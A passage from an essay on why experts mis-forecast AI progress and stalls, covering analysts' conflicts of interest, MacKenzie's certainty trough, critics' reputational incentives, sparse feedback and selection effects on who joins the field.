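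We can't correct insiders' forecasts by a fixed amount. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted to finish their theses (55.5 / 33.9). Stretching Simon's ten-year forecast for chess by the same factor moves it to 1974, but computers did not beat the world champion until 1997. The students knew that a thesis could be finished because others had done it, whereas nobody had built a champion chess program.

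The correction would also have made some forecasts worse. The researchers surveyed in 2023 already expected progress in mathematics to take far longer than it did. Few of them worked on the systems responsible for that progress, so they were more like the observers in the experiment than the students. Distance from the work can't be the whole explanation, because survey respondents also predicted too early a date for laundry-folding robots, which most of them were not building.

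### Money at stake

Some of the best evidence on financial stakes comes from the stock market, where researchers can check analysts' advice against later prices. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) examines American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. The bank that leads such a sale, the lead underwriter, investigates the company beforehand, so its analysts should know it unusually well. But the bank also earns fees from the company and hopes to earn more.

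The study compared 112 "buy" recommendations from lead underwriters' analysts with 102 from analysts at other firms. Over the following year, the shares that the underwriters' analysts recommended did 5.3 percentage points worse on average than shares in companies of similar size, and those that the other analysts recommended did 13.1 points better. The underwriters' choices had also tended to fall in the month before the recommendation, while the others had tended to rise. This fits the suspicion that the underwriters' analysts were trying to prop up their clients' share prices.

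Differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gap, because 12 of the 14 main banks gave better advice about other banks' clients than about their own. But the analysts may have been sincere. They may have taken an inside view of companies they knew well, or their banks may have won the business because they already thought more highly of those companies than other banks did. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals to choose between this last explanation and a conflict of interest. Twenty-three chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The poll can't establish what the analysts were thinking, but the bankers had no obvious reason to prefer the answer that reflected worse on their profession.

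Later work makes the harm to investors less certain. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, counted business that a bank hoped to win, as well as business it already had, as a source of conflict. Analysts with larger conflicts gave more favourable recommendations, especially during the stock market bubble of the late 1990s, but the size of the conflict made no difference to the shares' performance over the next year.

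A similar test for AI would compare people's forecasts for their own methods with their forecasts for others' methods. Piekniewski, LeCun and Sutskever each doubted an established method while promoting their own alternative. Their stakes in those alternatives may have shaped their opinions, but people also start companies because they already believe in an idea. Symbolics signed ten-year office leases, which suggests that its managers did not privately expect a slump.

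A financial stake in the outcome does not make a forecast wrong. About 41 per cent of the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended still beat those of similar companies over the next year. Altman and Amodei were right to deny a general plateau in 2024, although both were raising billions of dollars. Schank and John McDermott both had companies, yet they disagreed completely on the 1984 panel. It is sensible to give an interested party's forecast less weight, but not to assume that the opposite will happen.

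### Lunch with Dreyfus

Loyalty to colleagues can affect what people are willing to say even when they have no money at stake. Dreyfus later said that the AI researchers at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me", according to Crevier's 1993 history of AI. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus about AI but thought his colleagues were behaving childishly. He told Crevier that he deliberately let himself be seen eating with Dreyfus, and that he was the only member of the AI community to do so.

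Both men were recalling these events many years later, and by then Weizenbaum had himself fallen out with much of the field. Not everyone at MIT ignored Dreyfus, since Papert wrote a long reply to him and arranged his chess match. But if the story is broadly right, a younger researcher who agreed with Dreyfus had a good reason to keep quiet.

By avoiding Dreyfus, researchers may also have made his criticism worse. Someone could have told him over lunch why the MIT robot he later mocked was so slow. The explanation would not have changed his view of human intelligence, but he might have replaced a bad example with a better one that the researchers had to answer.

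Critics inside the field seem to have suffered less for their views, at least if they were well established. In 1976 Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which argued that computers should not do some jobs even if they can. McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review, but Weizenbaum kept his post at MIT. His objection was mainly moral, so his case is weak evidence of how the field treated people who predicted a stall. Drew McDermott is a better example. He mocked his colleagues' methods in 1976, and in 1984 he opened their panel on the dangers of a bust. DARPA put Schwartz in charge of its AI funding despite his scepticism.

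These men are easy to find because they had successful careers. Graduate students who lost a supervisor's support after voicing doubts would probably have left no record. The OpenAI employees who described Orion's disappointing results in 2024 did so anonymously, although they were also protecting themselves from being accused of leaking company secrets. If junior people keep their doubts private, a field will look more confident than its members are, even if nobody's own forecast has changed.

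Loyalty to a method can instead make insiders pessimistic about its rivals. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert were pessimistic about neural networks but not about AI as a whole. An outsider who asked them for forecasts would have got a badly wrong one for neural networks and an overly hopeful one for programs that manipulated symbols.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a similar mixture of attitudes towards nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), he thinks that doubt is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, lowest among committed users at one remove, and highest among people who are alienated from the technology or committed to a rival. He calls the idea that the people closest to a technology trust it most "an oversimplification". The trough in the title is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance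 from the work.

His example came from the research for his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. The United States tested its long-range missiles over the Pacific, but in a war most would have flown over the Arctic, so claims about their accuracy depended partly on calculation. The engineers who did the calculations knew which assumptions were shaky, while officials who only used the results tended to treat them as facts. Supporters of bomber aircraft doubted the missiles most. One of them, Barry Goldwater, made the missiles' accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post.

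The critics wanted different things. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes MacKenzie's account of how people used doubts about missile accuracy to argue for bombers, larger warheads, radio guidance and cancelling a new missile, the MX. Doubts about language models have also served various purposes. Marcus uses them to argue for combining neural networks with explicit rules, and LeCun to argue for systems that learn from video.

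Some people in the history of AI fit MacKenzie's curve well, but others do not.

| Position | Expected doubt | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Fairly high | Newell in 1962; Drew McDermott in 1976 | Simon and Gelernter, who were very confident |
| Managers, customers and investors | Lowest | Ohlander on DARPA's funding; Du Pont, which planned 2,000 expert systems | Schwartz, who distrusted the field he was funding |
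| Rivals and alienated critics | Highest | Dreyfus; Minsky and Papert on neural networks | Marcus in 2025, who was "modestly bullish" on general intelligence |

Armstrong's corrected figures are a fairer test than such a table, because it is too easy to choose examples that fit. Futurists were more likely than ordinary AI researchers to put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, and people outside both groups were the least likely. If futurists count as enthusiasts who don't do the research themselves, this is the pattern MacKenzie would expect. But the people trying to build general AI were closest to the work and the most hopeful. MacKenzie's curve seems to fit researchers who work on parts of the problem better than it fits those who have staked their careers on solving all of it.

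Another objection, made in the reading group's post, is that the curve's horizontal axis measures more than one thing. Engineers and officials differ in how close they are to the calculations, but Goldwater's politics set him apart. The same problem arises in AI, where a rival researcher may understand a system better than the manager who pays for it and still doubt it more.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested the idea on computer models of the climate, through interviews and by observing modellers at work. She found it hard to separate producers from users, since many groups contribute to a model and the same people may do both. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting a model's faults. Drew McDermott had made a similar complaint about AI programmers who gave their routines impressive names.

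MacKenzie was also writing about confidence in machines that already existed, so we can't learn much from his curve about when progress will stop. A builder who is unsure may think progress could be either fast or slow. McCarthy was very unsure when he gave a range of five to 500 years, but he was not forecasting a stall.

### How distance distorts a forecast

Outsiders often work from old information. Papert accused Dreyfus of relying on out-of-date anthologies, and today's outsiders can't see the models and test results that companies keep private. While the technology is improving, old information makes people underestimate it. During a bust, it can make them too optimistic, as when *Insight* praised the commercial appeal of expert system shells in 1988 while their makers were laying off staff.

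Insiders can be out of date about work they do not follow, as the 1984 panellists were about neural networks.

Outsiders may also mistake the failure of a method for the failure of a field. Dreyfus and Lighthill both saw the weakness of hand-written knowledge and concluded that general programs had a poor future. ALPAC avoided the mistake by forecasting only the immediate prospects for machine translation.

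Insiders can make this error too. Piekniewski, who worked on neural networks, judged deep learning in general by its progress on images. An insider may know about alternatives that an outsider might miss, but have decided years ago that they are hopeless.

Bold predictions also attract attention. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts most sought after by the media tended to be more overconfident. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang examined economists' forecasts from a regular *Wall Street Journal* survey. The economists who had most often been right about extreme outcomes had the worst overall records, because many of their other extreme forecasts had failed.

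A critic can do well out of this even if most of the warnings are wrong. Suppose that correctly predicting a stall adds *G* to a critic's reputation and a false alarm takes away *L*. If the chance of a stall is *p*, a warning pays on average when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If people remember a successful warning ten times as well as a false alarm, then *G* = 10*L*, and the critic can expect to gain reputation by giving a warning whenever the chance of a stall is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With two stalls in twelve five-year periods, the chance is about 17 per cent, so this critic should predict a stall every time. Two successes and ten false alarms would improve the critic's reputation (2 × 10*L* − 10*L* = 10*L*) but produce a terrible Brier score.

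Some AI critics seem to have faced few consequences for their false alarms. Marcus warned of a wall in AI progress in 2018 and 2022, and journalists were still quoting him in 2025, though that may be because he was right about the unreliability of language models. He does take a real risk in his bet with Brundage, as Brooks does in his yearly scorecards.

Optimists have suffered just as little for wrong forecasts. Simon shared the Turing Award with Newell in 1975 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, years after his four predictions had missed their deadline. Both prizes were for his research, but his failed forecasts plainly did him little harm. An insider's promise can also bring in a grant long before anyone can check it.

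Outsiders may expect delays even when they have nothing to gain from pessimism. In an experiment by Buehler and colleagues, the observers were students earning course credit, with no audience to impress, and they were still too pessimistic. They may have known too little about how the other students would get the work done, and so assumed that there was no way around an obstacle when they couldn't see one.

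### Feedback and the dating of a stall

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau argued that how well experts judge depends a lot on the task, which helps explain why they do well at weather forecasting and livestock judging but badly at stockbroking and parole decisions. He listed ten task features that help experts judge well, and Armstrong and Sotala later used the list to explain why predictions of human-level AI are so poor. Making a program work differs greatly from predicting when AI progress will stall on six of these features.

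| Feature that helps experts | Making a program work | Dating a stall |
|---|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | The program changes only when someone changes it | Methods, budgets and fashions all change |
| The judgement is about things, not behaviour | Mostly about a machine | Partly about funders, customers and competitors |
| The task repeats | Many tests a day | Two AI winters at most since the 1960s |
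| Feedback is available | Often within minutes | After several years |
| The problem divides into parts | Usually | With difficulty, since results affect funding and funding affects results |
| Objective analysis is possible | Tests and error reports | No agreed measure of when a stall has begun |

Prompt feedback is probably the most important of these. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day for ten years gets about 3,650 answers, each within a day. An AI researcher who forecasts whether a stall will begin in each five-year period gets two in the same decade. A forty-year career provides eight, far too few to learn whether "60 per cent" should have been "30 per cent".

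The engineers who maintained R1 became very good at tracing each mistake to the rule that caused it. But they couldn't have learned from the rules that ordinary workstations were about to undercut Lisp machines, or that DARPA would appoint a sceptic. John McDermott, who built R1, was a better judge of the systems than of their sponsors, because he had years of feedback on whether such programs worked and hardly any on why sponsors left.

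Closeness is more useful when insiders can already see the cause of a stall. Schank knew in 1984 that companies were hiring people with very little training, and OpenAI's employees knew in 2024 that Orion was disappointing. Both were reporting something that had already happened. To forecast a stall, they also had to judge how long the problem would last and whether someone else would find a way round it, and their experience helped much less with that.

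### Who joins a field and who stays

Surveys of researchers also have a selection problem, because people choose their careers. A student who thinks AI is about to succeed has more reason to study it than one who thinks it is hopeless, and a researcher who loses faith has more reason to leave. The field's average opinion can therefore be optimistic even if no one in it has misread the evidence.

If 30 of 100 optimistic students and 10 of 100 equally able pessimistic ones go into AI, optimists make up 75 per cent of the field. If a fifth of those optimists and half of those pessimists leave over the next ten years, 24 optimists and 5 pessimists remain. Optimists are then 83 per cent of the field, although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider might take the rise as a sign that the experts had seen something encouraging.

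These numbers are invented, and it is hard to say how strong the effect has been in AI. Winograd left the field and became a critic of its methods, which fits the pattern. The optimism of people trying to build general AI fits it too, since few would spend their lives on a goal they thought was centuries away. But those researchers may also have known more about the problem than others. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask students for their forecasts before they chose a subject, then follow them for years.

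Michie's 1972 poll found plenty of doubters in the field, so selection had not left only optimists. People join a field for many reasons, such as a good supervisor, an interesting puzzle or a salary. In a boom, the money may attract people with no strong opinion about the technology, and after a bust the most committed believers may be the ones who stay. If so, the field's average opinion could be most biased toward optimism just after a collapse, when outsiders might expect its members to have become more realistic.

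Outsiders select themselves too. Few philosophers would write a long paper to say that AI was going well, and an editor would have little reason to publish one. The academics who answered the AAAI survey in 2025 may also have been an unusual group, because researchers who believed strongly in scaling had good reasons to join the companies that could afford it. That could partly explain why so many respondents doubted that scaling alone would produce general intelligence.

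Tracking how the same people answer the same questions over several years can reduce the problem, because newcomers cannot then shift the average, although people who drop out still can. The LEAP panel, which began in 2025, works roughly this way. Its members may have started out too hopeful or too doubtful because of the careers they had chosen, but a sudden change in their answers would be harder to attribute to new people joining the field.
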